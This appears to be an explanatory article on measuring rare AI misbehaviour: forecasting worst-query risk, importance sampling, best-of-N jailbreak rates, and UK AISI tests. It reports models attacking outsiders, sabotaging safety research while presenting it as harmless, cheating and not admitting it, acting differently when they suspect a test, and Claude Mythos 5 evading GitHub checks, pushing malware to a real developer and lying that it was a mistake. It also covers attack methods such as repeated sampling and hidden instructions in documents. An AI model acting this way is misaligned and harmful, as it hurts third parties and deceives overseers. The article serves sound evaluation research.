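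The forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. But the average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method that assumed normally distributed scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Underestimating risk is the more dangerous mistake for a safety decision, and the simpler method did so in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

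The probability of one fixed sentence is a poor measure of harm, since a model can give the same instructions in many wordings. In a smaller experiment, the researchers therefore sampled at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key term anywhere in them. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would fail more than half the time. The method also worked fairly well when the researchers asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown and varied the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model). However, a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may not match what it would do as an agent.

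The main assumption is that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues varied only the number of queries, and they acknowledge that attackers adapt and that customers find new uses for a model. Ten scores are also few to fit a line to, and a test set may be too small to reach the part of the tail where the pattern holds. Their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test, but a real one could be millions of times larger.

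### Probabilities too small to count

Forecasting requires an elicitation probability for each query, and counting is hopeless when that probability is one in a million. *Importance sampling* avoids some of the work by sampling from a different distribution in which the event is common and then correcting for the change. If p(y) is the original probability of text y, q(y) is its probability under the substitute, and h(y) is 1 for a harmful text and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k samples is

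(1/k) Σ h(yᵢ) p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ).

Suppose the substitute produces harm in 100 of 1,000 samples, and each harmful text is 100,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimated probability of harm is then 0.1 × 0.00001, or one in a million.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often random inputs make a given token a model's top choice. They used three tiny transformers with one, two and four layers. For each case, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to obtain reference probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each estimation method could then use only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these events even once.

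Importance sampling was the most accurate method. Wu and Hilton also tried *activation extrapolation*, which estimates the probability of a rare event without having to find an example of it. One version splits the model's internal values on each input into two uncorrelated parts and recombines the parts from different inputs, which turns a modest sample into billions of artificial cases. Activation extrapolation was more accurate than ordinary sampling, and Wu and Hilton still consider it promising because the probability of some events is easy to estimate even when examples are almost impossible to find. For example, nobody can find an input that a secure scrambling function turns into a chosen output, but it is easy to calculate how rare such inputs are.

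In their experiments, all the randomness came from the inputs because the models decoded greedily. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes this problem from estimating how often repeated sampling from one fixed query causes harm. The second problem is closer to the concern about distributions over traces.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models give harmful responses to fixed queries. They made an unsafe version of each model by adjusting its internal values and used it as the substitute distribution. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000. Greedy decoding would have missed most of the risk. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313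 harmful requests under greedy decoding, but 74% at least once in 10,000 samples at temperature 1.

They also found that the chance of a harmful answer varied greatly between wordings of the same request. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would answer a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes harmfully about once in eight million tries. For the most dangerous of 25 rewordings, the chance was 28%. The lowest of these estimates are uncertain, because the researchers could check them only against 10,000 ordinary samples. Even so, the gap is so wide that a precise estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to how the model responds when customers phrase the request their own way.

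Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead train the substitute model by changing the original model's weights. Unlike Angell and colleagues' method, theirs doesn't need examples of the rare behaviour to start with. On over 300 artificial events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion, it was far more efficient than ordinary sampling. For the rarest events in one set, it used on average less than 1/800 as much computation, including training.

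Importance sampling can fail without any obvious sign. If the substitute rarely produces one of the ways the model can cause harm, most samples will omit it and the estimate will usually be too low. The evidence also comes from small or simple settings. Yang and colleagues' largest model had about 2.6 billion parameters, and Angell and colleagues tested models without reasoning traces on single questions. Both methods require access to the model's weights.

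In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) present RareTrap, a method that needs only a model's answers. It generates artificial prompts from a fixed distribution, keeps those that produce the most extreme responses, and searches for similar prompts that produce even more extreme ones. If each of three rounds keeps the top tenth and half of the final group passes the danger threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or one in 2,000. The researchers used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often prompts would cause extremely long responses. Because they used greedy decoding, the estimate covers only variation in the prompts. They caution that it doesn't show how often real users would encounter the behaviour.

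### AISI's simulated attacks

The most striking recent rates are high enough to measure by counting. After the July 2026 incident, AISI tested whether models would again attack outsiders during a hacking exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, in which each of 100 scenarios gives a model a permitted target and a summary of many failed attempts to break in. A second language model makes up the output of every command, so nothing reaches the real internet. The worst outcome is an attempt to deliver malicious code to an unrelated software project. AISI switched off the developers' misuse filters.

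| Model | Rollouts | Attempted delivery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | 56% to 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 27% to 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | 5% to 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 5% to 10% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | 0.4% to 2.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | 0.1% to 1.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | below 1.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | below 0.6% |

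The intervals are calculated here from the rounded rates, as if every rollout were independent. They are too narrow because each model was run on the same 100 scenarios two to five times. If repeats of a scenario always ended the same way, the interval would be 50% to 69% for Mythos 5 and 24% to 42% for Astra. Those two intervals would still not overlap, but the observed rate of zero for Opus 5.5 would rule out only rates above about 3%.

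AISI generated the scenarios with a prompt that described the kinds of situations likely to elicit the behaviour, so the 60% does not estimate how often Mythos 5 attacks outsiders in ordinary hacking exercises. The rates are most useful for comparing models on the same scenarios.

These rates also don't separate unwillingness from inability. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't complete an attack, their traces mostly mentioned practical barriers, such as failing to create an account. The other models mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the rules. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a rate of zero, but GPT-5.5 might have a higher rate if attacks were easier. The length of the test also matters, since Opus 4.8 reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 rollouts and might have gone further with a higher limit.

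*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), an earlier report, used the same kind of test on OpenAI's models and found rates of 29% for Astra, 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5. The difference between 29% and 32% for Astra could easily be due to chance. The measured rate also depends heavily on the choice of scenarios. On ten scenarios that had most often provoked misbehavior from Astra in early testing, it attempted delivery in 26 of 50 rollouts (52%).

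On those ten scenarios, adding the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the prompt reduced the count to 4 of 49, lowering the misbehaviour rate about sixfold. The drop is unlikely to be chance, but we can't tell from ten hand-picked scenarios how well the sentence would work elsewhere.

Evaluators can also disagree about what counts as misbehaviour. On the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of rollouts. It always received an automatic reply telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of rollouts it treated this as approval. Souly and colleagues count the attacks that followed as unsanctioned. An evaluator who read the reply as consent would report a lower rate from the same rollouts.

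### Sabotage and cheating

UK AISI has also tested whether models would undermine AI safety research while working as research assistants inside an AI company. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes 297 scenarios, which vary the purpose of the research, the method, and whether the work threatens the model's own continued operation. AISI found no spontaneous sabotage by any of the four Claude models it tested. If each scenario had supplied one independent rollout from the relevant kind of work, the upper limit on the sabotage rate would be the 1% calculated above. But AISI designed the scenarios rather than drawing them at random from real research, so the limit doesn't directly apply to a company's actual projects.

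In a second test, AISI began each rollout with a prefix in which another model had already started to sabotage the work. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued after a prefix that included reasoning about sabotage, in 65% of cases it reasoned about sabotage in its trace but presented the work as harmless in its public account. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did this in 5% to 8% of such cases.

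The 7% measures how often the model continues the sabotage when given a prefix that has already started it. An overall rate would also depend on how often Mythos Preview reaches such a prefix by itself, which the first test suggests is rare. Multiplying the two rates would be unreliable because the prefixes came from another model, and Macar and colleagues found that models often abandon a line of reasoning they wouldn't have written. A model that had started the sabotage itself might be more likely to finish it. The 7% applies most directly when one agent takes over another's unfinished work.

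Cheating is much more common than spontaneous sabotage. AISI defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal by breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope. In AISI's hacking tests, every model it examined attempted to cheat in some rollouts. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that weren't the target, and probed the testing software for the answer. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter as well as ability.

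Asking the models whether they had cheated was not a reliable way to count the cases, because they did not consistently admit it. They described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, so the rate of cheating under AISI's definition may include cases that were not deliberately dishonest.

### Errors that more rollouts leave in place

More rollouts reduce chance variation, and more prompts reduce the risk of an unlucky selection. Neither corrects a mistake that affects every rollout in the same way.

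The judge that labels the rollouts can flag harmless ones by mistake. When harm is rare, these false alarms can outnumber the real cases, as a live monitor's can, and a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the inflated rate. In the tests for spontaneous sabotage, the automated judge reported some cases, but UK AISI attributed them to the judge's errors after people read the transcripts. People can check the flagged rollouts when there are few, but this won't find the cases the judge missed.

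The same problem affects claims that a model eventually does something harmful. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one of 10,000 samples for 63% of prompts whose answers were all harmless. Angell and colleagues found at least one "harmful" answer for only 18% of requests to Olmo-3-7B, so the false alarm rate for this model must have been lower than one in 10,000.

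Evaluation awareness is a more serious threat. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real customers, so evaluators would sample from the wrong distribution. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of rollouts when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 95% of test rollouts and 5% of real ones, the measured rate will be 0.25% and the real rate 4.75%, which is 19 times as high. With 10,000 test rollouts, the evaluator would report an interval of roughly 0.15% to 0.35%, well below the real rate.

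This could explain part of the improvement in AISI's table. Mythos 5 wrote in only 2% of its rollouts that it might be in an alignment test. The newer Claude models, which rarely or never attempted delivery, wrote this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the decline comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

An evaluator could look only at the rollouts in which the model doesn't mention a test. In the invented example, that would recover the correct 5%, but only if the model always writes down its suspicions and the remaining scenarios are typical. Neither assumption is safe. Mythos 5 identified the purpose of the test in 45% of cases when AISI asked it afterwards. In the sabotage study, all the models could reliably distinguish AISI's scenarios from real use when asked.

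A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may also behave worse, because it may believe nobody can get hurt. In 89% of rollouts, Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. Its 32% may therefore overstate how often it would misbehave with real tools. AISI still treats the result as a warning, partly because Astra broke the rules whether or not the targets were real. Models also sometimes mistake real deployment for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found signs of this in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic.

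The most direct remedy is to make tests resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes having a new model write the next reply in real conversations with earlier models. It then compares the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates after release, using about 1.3 million conversations. Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks ahead of GPT-5.6 launch* reports that GPT-5.2 recognised a test 99.72% of the time in traditional evaluations and 5.12% of the time in simulated deployment. In real use, it mistook ordinary requests for tests 5.38% of the time.

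The forecasts were useful but not exact. When a behaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, OpenAI predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time for GPT-5.4, compared with 54% using a set of difficult prompts. In 8 of 11 cases in another comparison, the simulation's estimate was closer to the true rate than the previous model's rate was. A method no better than a coin toss would do at least that well about 11% of the time. The rate of one form of cheating, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, differed by a factor of ten or more between the simulation and real use.

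Conversations with agents are the hardest to replay. A chat model needs only the earlier messages, but an agent's next step can also depend on files, network services and other software, which the simulation has to imitate convincingly. AISI's hacking scenarios rely on the same kind of imitation, and Astra correctly identified some of the errors in it.

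## Red-teaming with one attempt and with many

Most customers take a model's first answer, but an attacker can keep asking. A *red team*, which attacks a model to find its failures before someone else does, usually reports an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests it got the model to answer. For the same model and requests, this rate can be 0% with one attempt per request and 50% with a hundred.

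### Success within k attempts

Let q be the elicitation probability of one request. If k attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − q)^k, so the probability of success within k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of a request with a 1% chance of success on each attempt. Over 90 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 60%, although the model is no more likely to answer on the last attempt than on the first. If each attempt has a small probability q of success, an attacker needs about 0.7/q attempts to have an even chance of succeeding at least once.

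Under greedy decoding, an attacker gains almost nothing by repeating a request, so a red team that tests only at temperature 0 can't estimate q for a service that samples its outputs.

Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with a request to which the greedy answer was safe. They labelled three of 16 answers, including the greedy one, as harmful. If q is therefore about 3/16, or 0.19, the chance that 16 new samples would include a harmful answer is about 96%. They write in a caption that a batch of 16 "almost surely" contains one, but at 96%, about one batch in 28 would contain none. The estimate is also rough. The 95% interval for q runs from about 7% to 43%, so the chance for a new batch could be as low as 66%.

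Joshi and colleagues picked this request because its greedy answer was safe, and they describe their cases as illustrative. The case shows that the risk can be high even when the greedy answer is safe, but not how often this happens. Selecting for a safe greedy answer also excludes the opposite case, in which the greedy answer is harmful and most samples are safe.

Joshi and colleagues also compare seven models on larger sets of harmful requests. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the success rate was 6% with greedy decoding and 32% within eight samples. For a model trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs, the rates were 3% and 28%. They conclude that more capable models hide more of their risk from greedy tests. However, the caption to these results refers to "our simulations", so they are weak evidence about real models. The figures also support a milder conclusion, because the gap between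 the two rates was almost constant for five of the seven models, at 25 to 27 percentage points. The share of the risk that greedy tests missed rose mainly because the greedy success rate fell. Because the comparison sets eight attempts against one, it doesn't separate the effect of sampling from the effect of trying more often.

### When requests differ in risk

The formula works for one request with a fixed q. It can be badly wrong if a red team uses q averaged over many requests. In the earlier mix of ten prompts, one leads to harm 25.8% of the time and the others never do, so the average is 2.58%.

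| Attempts per prompt | Formula with the average q | Actual share of prompts that produce harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 23% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 93% | 10% |

With more attempts, success on the risky prompt becomes nearly certain, but the other nine prompts still can't produce harm. Whenever q varies between prompts, using the average q in the formula overstates the success rate for every k above 1.

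The average compliance rate can also stay the same while the rates for individual prompts change. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, wrote 440 unsafe requests, ten on each of 44 topics, and compared more than 50 models by how often they complied. Suppose a model complies with such requests 20% of the time at both temperature 0 and temperature 0.7. Out of every 100 requests, it might always comply with the same 20 at temperature 0, while at 0.7 it complies with each of those 80% of the time and with each of the other 80 requests 5% of the time. With ten attempts at each request, an attacker would succeed on 20 requests at temperature 0 and on about 52 at temperature 0.7.

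Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, found that a model can respond differently to the same request on different attempts. Larsen tested four open models, each with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for 70,080 answers in total. A language model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the answers to 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label.

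| Model | Requests with mixed labels at temperature 0 | At temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Average compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, so an evaluator who looked only at the average might choose that temperature as the safest. Larsen suggests that some answers at this temperature may have been too incoherent to help anyone. The average could therefore change little, or even improve, while answers to individual requests became less predictable.

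Some changes of label are not safety failures. A request counts as mixed even if the model refuses 19 times and partly complies once. Labeling errors also explain at least 9 of the 81 mixed cases for Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0. Instability also varied by topic. Of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label. The figure was 22% for hacking requests and zero for the 15 requests about self-harm. Much of the instability therefore concerned requests where the harm of answering is debatable.

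Larsen also asks how many samples an evaluator needs to find a model's usual response. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer at temperature 1 matched the majority label 90% of the time, and three answers did so about 95% of the time. But the majority label is the wrong target for a red team because it hides rare compliance. A request that the model refuses in 19 of 20 answers counts as stable, but if the model's true compliance rate is one in 20, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

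### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

A red team can avoid the problem with averages by estimating q separately for each request, applying the formula to each estimate, and averaging the results. This tends to err in the opposite direction. If a request has a true q of 0.5%, there is a 61% chance that 100 attempts will all fail. In that case, the red team would estimate q as zero and predict that the request will never succeed, although there is a more than 99% chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed.

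Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this error in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They tested 159 harmful requests with 12 combinations of three attacks, two models and two automated judges. In 11 combinations, the estimate based on 100 attempts per request was lower than the actual success rate at 1,000 attempts, and in the other both were 100%. The average error was 12 percentage points. In one case with GPT-4.1-mini, an older OpenAI model, the estimate was 77% and the actual success rate was 93%.

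Feng and colleagues' own method assumes that q varies across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its shape depends on two parameters, α and β. If R(k) is the share of requests that resist k attempts, then for large k

R(k) ≈ R(n) × (n/k)^α,

where n is the number of attempts the red team has already made on each request. The parameter α depends on how many requests have a very low q. If α is 0.4 and 40% of requests have resisted 100 attempts, about 16% will resist 1,000. For a single request, the chance of continued resistance falls exponentially. Across a varied set it falls more slowly, because the easy requests succeed early and leave the hard ones.

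This method reduced the average error from 12 points to 1.7, but it extrapolated only tenfold. The beta distribution also implies that every request will eventually succeed, so if a model never answers some requests, the forecast will become too pessimistic as k grows. The method treats each attempt as a fresh draw of the attacker's wording, the model's answer and the judge's verdict, so its q is not the elicitation probability of one fixed prompt.

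According to Feng and colleagues, Hughes and colleagues found in 2024 that under repeated sampling, −ln(success rate) fell roughly as a power of the number of attempts. The steepness varied a great deal with the attack, the model and the judge, so the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. By 1,000 attempts, its success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for the other. A company that tested each attack once would have concentrated on the one that was less dangerous under repeated attempts.

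Nguyen and colleagues found a similar reversal with an older open model, Vicuna-7B. One attack succeeded on 32% of requests with one answer per request, and another succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When the researchers allowed both attacks up to five answers per request, the first succeeded on 66% and the second on 16%. They also reduced the number of separate searches the second attack could run, so the change in the number of answers may not explain the whole difference.

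### Asking plainly, a hundred times

In the same study, the researchers sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, 100 times each, without any attack or change in wording. They used a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software that ran the model. Llama had answered none of the requests in the main experiment, which sampled one answer per request, but it answered half of them at least once in 100 attempts, according to a language model that judged whether each answer was specific and convincing.

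By that judge's labels, plain repetition succeeded on more requests than any of the eight attacks in the main experiment, the best of which succeeded on 30%. But the attacks had far fewer attempts, between one and 25 per request. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend giving unmodified requests the same number of attempts as the attack, so that a red team doesn't credit the attack with successes that came from asking more often.

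The figure of 50% depends on the judge. A simple check that counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success gave 100%, and a trained classifier gave 80%. One of the researchers read the answers and estimated about 42%, though the researchers call this check informal. Some of the supposed successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

Repeated attempts make this problem worse, because one mistaken verdict among 100 is enough to count a request as a success. The measured success rate can therefore rise with more attempts because of the judge's errors as well as the model's answers. The hand check suggests that most of the rise in this experiment was real.

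A success rate of 50% within 100 attempts implies an average q of at least 0.7% per attempt, if the judge was right. At that rate, 50 requests tried once each would produce no harmful answer about 70% of the time. The clean result in the main experiment was therefore unsurprising and couldn't have ruled out the later failures.

### Using the greedy answer as a safeguard

The results so far favour sampling over greedy decoding for measuring risk, but the greedy answer can be more useful for reducing it. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that high temperatures weaken refusals. It cites Huang and colleagues, who found that changing settings such as temperature was enough to make aligned open models give many more harmful answers.

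The method first generates the opening of the greedy answer and compares it with a list of known refusal openings. If the text stops matching, it discards the text and samples an answer to the original prompt in the usual way. If the text keeps matching to the end, the user receives the greedy refusal. The check usually needs only a few tokens, and it added 2% to 4% to the typical response time for prompts the model didn't refuse.

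Howard and colleagues tested seven open models on 2,650 prompts, about half of which called for a refusal. They then sampled ten answers from each model to every prompt it had refused under greedy decoding. The table gives the share of these prompts with at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal, as a range across the models.

| Temperature | Ordinary sampling | With the greedy check |
|---|---|---|
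| 1.0 | 3% to 17% | 1% to 10% |
| 1.5 | 6% to 26% | 1% to 11% |
| 2.0 | 15% to 38% | 2% to 12% |

The check helps because the decision to refuse is nearly the same on every attempt. Most refused prompts stay refused however often the attacker repeats them, whereas ordinary sampling gives the attacker a new chance each time.

The method deliberately replaces the distribution with its greedy answer for prompts where that answer is a refusal. The greedy answer need not be representative of the others. If it were, sampled answers would also be refusals and the check would be unnecessary. The method adds no protection for prompts where the greedy answer complies, or for prompts that the model answers harmlessly under greedy decoding, for which 0.7% to 1.4% of samples at temperature 2 were harmful.

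An attacker can also reword the request, which produces a new greedy answer. Joshi and colleagues point out that once an attacker finds wording that works under deterministic decoding, it works reliably. Angell and colleagues found that the chance of a harmful answer varied greatly with the wording, which suggests that this could matter a great deal. The check may also be less useful for reasoning models and agents. Howard and colleagues ran the models without reasoning and limited answers to 128 tokens, and an agent that decides halfway through a task to delete a file may not begin with anything like a refusal.

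### When more samples find nothing safe

Defenders can use repeated sampling too. If each continuation has probability s of being safe, a defender could generate k of them and keep the safest, and at least one would be safe with probability 1 − (1 − s)^k. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, found that this hardly worked for three open reasoning models under attack. They sampled up to 20 versions of the next reasoning step and scored each with a separate safety model, but even the best of the 20 stayed below the safety threshold.

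The researchers then inserted the words "Wait, think safely" before sampling the next step. The best of only two samples was then above the threshold. Their full method, SafeThink, scores each reasoning step and inserts the phrase when a step's score falls below the threshold. It reduced the attack success rate from 63% to 6% for one model and from 69% to 6% for another model on a different benchmark. Inserting the phrase within the first one to three steps was usually enough.

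Sampling 20 times from the original context would have suggested that the models had almost no tendency to reason safely, but adding a few words showed that they could. The distribution for one prompt and prefix describes what the model does in that context. Researchers may learn more about what else the model could do by changing the context than by drawing more samples.

Ghosal and colleagues sampled single reasoning steps rather than whole traces, so they didn't show that safe final answers were equally rare. They describe the probability of a safe step as "vanishing", but even if all 20 samples from one point were unsafe, that probability could still be as high as 14%. They chose the phrase by testing candidates on examples from the same four benchmarks they used for evaluation, so it may work less well against other attacks.

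The phrase is an off-policy edit, since the candidates came from GPT-4 rather than the models under test. Macar and colleagues found that such edits had almost no effect on blackmail, so this one's success suggests that the effect depends on the wording and the task. Ghosal and colleagues' comparison supports this, because similar phrases that didn't explicitly mention safety, such as "Wait, think again", did not bring the reasoning above the threshold.

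### How many attempts does an attacker have?

Joshi and colleagues use 8 to 32 attempts to represent people who press a button to regenerate an answer. Feng and colleagues consider automated attackers, who can make thousands of attempts. In three of Feng and colleagues' combinations of attack, model and judge, the attack needed between 223 and 484 attempts per request to succeed on 95% of requests. A short program could make that many attempts, though even a patient person would find it tedious by hand.

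Someone who downloads an open model can make as many attempts as their computers allow, and no company can observe or stop them. For a model behind a commercial service, the limit depends partly on how quickly the company notices. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability q, and each failed attempt leads the company to block the account with probability d. The chance of success before a block is

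q / (q + (1 − q)d).

If q is 1% and d is 5%, this is about 17%, whereas an attacker who is never blocked would eventually succeed. If the company treated each account separately, an attacker with ten accounts would have an 84% chance of succeeding with at least one. A company can therefore reduce the risk by linking related accounts as well as by training the model to refuse more often.

An attacker also has to recognise a success. This is easy if the goal is a rude poem, but much harder if it is a set of laboratory instructions that the attacker lacks the knowledge to check. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, one attack succeeded on 96% of requests by the check for refusal phrases and on 2.7% by the stricter judge. For one model, 31 of the 50 answers selected for review merely restated the request. Someone who can't tell a working answer from a plausible one gains less from a hundred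 answers than the formula suggests, because they still have to choose which to trust.

An attacker can get many attempts without repeating the attack. If an attacker hides instructions in a public document, every agent that reads the document gives the attacker another attempt. If 10,000 agents read it and each has a 0.1% chance of obeying, ten will obey on average. A company may be unable to limit these attempts by blocking accounts, because the accounts belong to its own customers.

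No single value of k suits all these attackers, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing the success rate as a curve against the number of attempts. A company could then read off the rate at 10 attempts for a casual user and at 1,000 for an automated attacker.

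## Explaining one incident by replaying it

An investigator studying an incident can't choose the prompt or the number of attempts, because the run has already happened. After the hacking exercise of July 2026, AISI and Anthropic wanted to know why Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a software maintainer unconnected to the test. They read the transcript of that run, then generated many new rollouts from points inside it.

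### What the transcript showed

The model had to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model tried permitted methods first. When those failed, it concluded that the target machines were getting software from GitHub. It then searched GitHub for projects related to the exercise, since the target might install malicious code hidden in one of them.

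The project it chose belonged to a real developer and had no established link to the exercise. Mythos 5 evaded GitHub's sign-up checks, proposed a code change containing malware, and emailed the developer to ask for approval. When another user warned that the code was malicious, the model said it was an honest mistake and claimed to have fixed it, but had inserted a new version of the malware. The run ended only when the model reached its token limit.

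The log shows what Mythos 5 did and in what order, but the model's statements about its surroundings were inconsistent. In a passage quoted in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model wrote that GitHub was probably "genuinely real". Yet it called the people it was targeting "personas" and treated them as part of the exercise. In August, AISI wrote that it couldn't be certain when the model understood that its actions had real effects.

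The log alone isn't enough to determine whether the model believed its targets were simulated and, if so, whether it attacked for that reason. The answer matters because a clear statement of which systems are real should prevent similar attacks if the belief drove this one, but won't help much if the model would have attacked anyway.

### Replaying the run from a summary

Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI made use of a standard feature of long agent runs. When a run exceeds the amount of text a model can process at once, the software has the model summarise its work so far and continue from the summary, which is called *compaction*. Their replay had four steps:

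1. Stop the original transcript before a key event and have the model summarise it. In the main experiment, the event was the submission of the malicious code.
2. Edit the summary to add or remove information.
3. Let the model resume the task from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. As in AISI's 100 simulated scenarios, a second language model makes up the result of each command, this time from information in the original transcript.
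4. Separately, ask the model directly whether the attack is in scope and whether it would harm a real person.

The researchers wrote 16 edits. One added a statement that the attack would affect real people, and another added that the task never named the maintainer's account. Others removed details that Mythos 5 had cited as signs of a staged exercise. The researchers ran 25 rollouts per model at each of nine levels, from no edits to all 16.

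When asked after about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour didn't change. It continued the attack in all 25 rollouts with 16 edits, so the true rate in this set-up is probably at least 89%. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, and the model still continued in 3 of 25 rollouts (12%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 30%). These counts include rollouts in which the model only prepared an attack.

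Other models showed a similar gap between words and actions. Six of the seven in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Attacking rollouts often contained no explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The share that did contain such reasoning ranged from 11% to 57%, depending on the model.

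### How far the replay resembles the incident

The replay started from a text that differed from the one Mythos 5 read in July. The model's own summary had used misleading words such as "persona" and "sim", and the researchers replaced them with neutral ones even in the otherwise unedited version. The results show that Mythos 5 would continue the attack without those words, but not whether the words contributed to its original choice of plan.

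When the replay began, the model had already opened a GitHub account and posted hidden instructions for the maintainer's AI coding tool. Even with all 16 edits, the summary still listed a code change with a hidden payload as a next step. The model was therefore reading what looked like its own notes, which contained both facts that counted against the attack and a plan to carry it out. The facts had no visible effect, but a direct order stopped the attack in 22 of 25 rollouts. Mythos 5 may have treated the plan as an instruction that only another instruction could override.

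The edits were also off-policy, and Macar and colleagues found that models often ignore text they wouldn't have written. That can't fully explain the result, because the edits changed the model's answers to direct questions, so it hadn't ignored them, and because the order not to attack was off-policy too.

A replay shows what a model tends to do from a given point. Whether the July run itself would have continued if its summary had been different depends on that run's random draws. Fixed-noise methods try to preserve those draws, while resampling replaces them. The distinction matters less when nearly all rollouts end the same way. If at least 89% of possible draws lead to an attack with the edits, and at least 89% do so without them, then at least 87% of the draws that lead to an attack without the edits would also lead to one with them. This bound requires no assumptions about the sampler,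 but it applies to a simulated version of the incident.

### Two investigations of the same transcripts

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October, the same day as AISI's analysis, covers the nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs in which the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic found that the model repeatedly guessed the evaluation computer's password in six of the eight less serious runs, and in five tried to plant instructions to influence an AI code reviewer. These runs took place on the real internet, so they provide evidence, without any simulation, that the model broke the rules more than once.

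Anthropic agrees with AISI that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer models behaved much better. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, but AISI can't tell whether it came from that or from the models getting better at recognizing tests. Their agreement on other points is weaker evidence than agreement between two fully separate studies would be, because the teams used the same transcripts and discussed their findings as they worked. METR is also due to review the transcripts.

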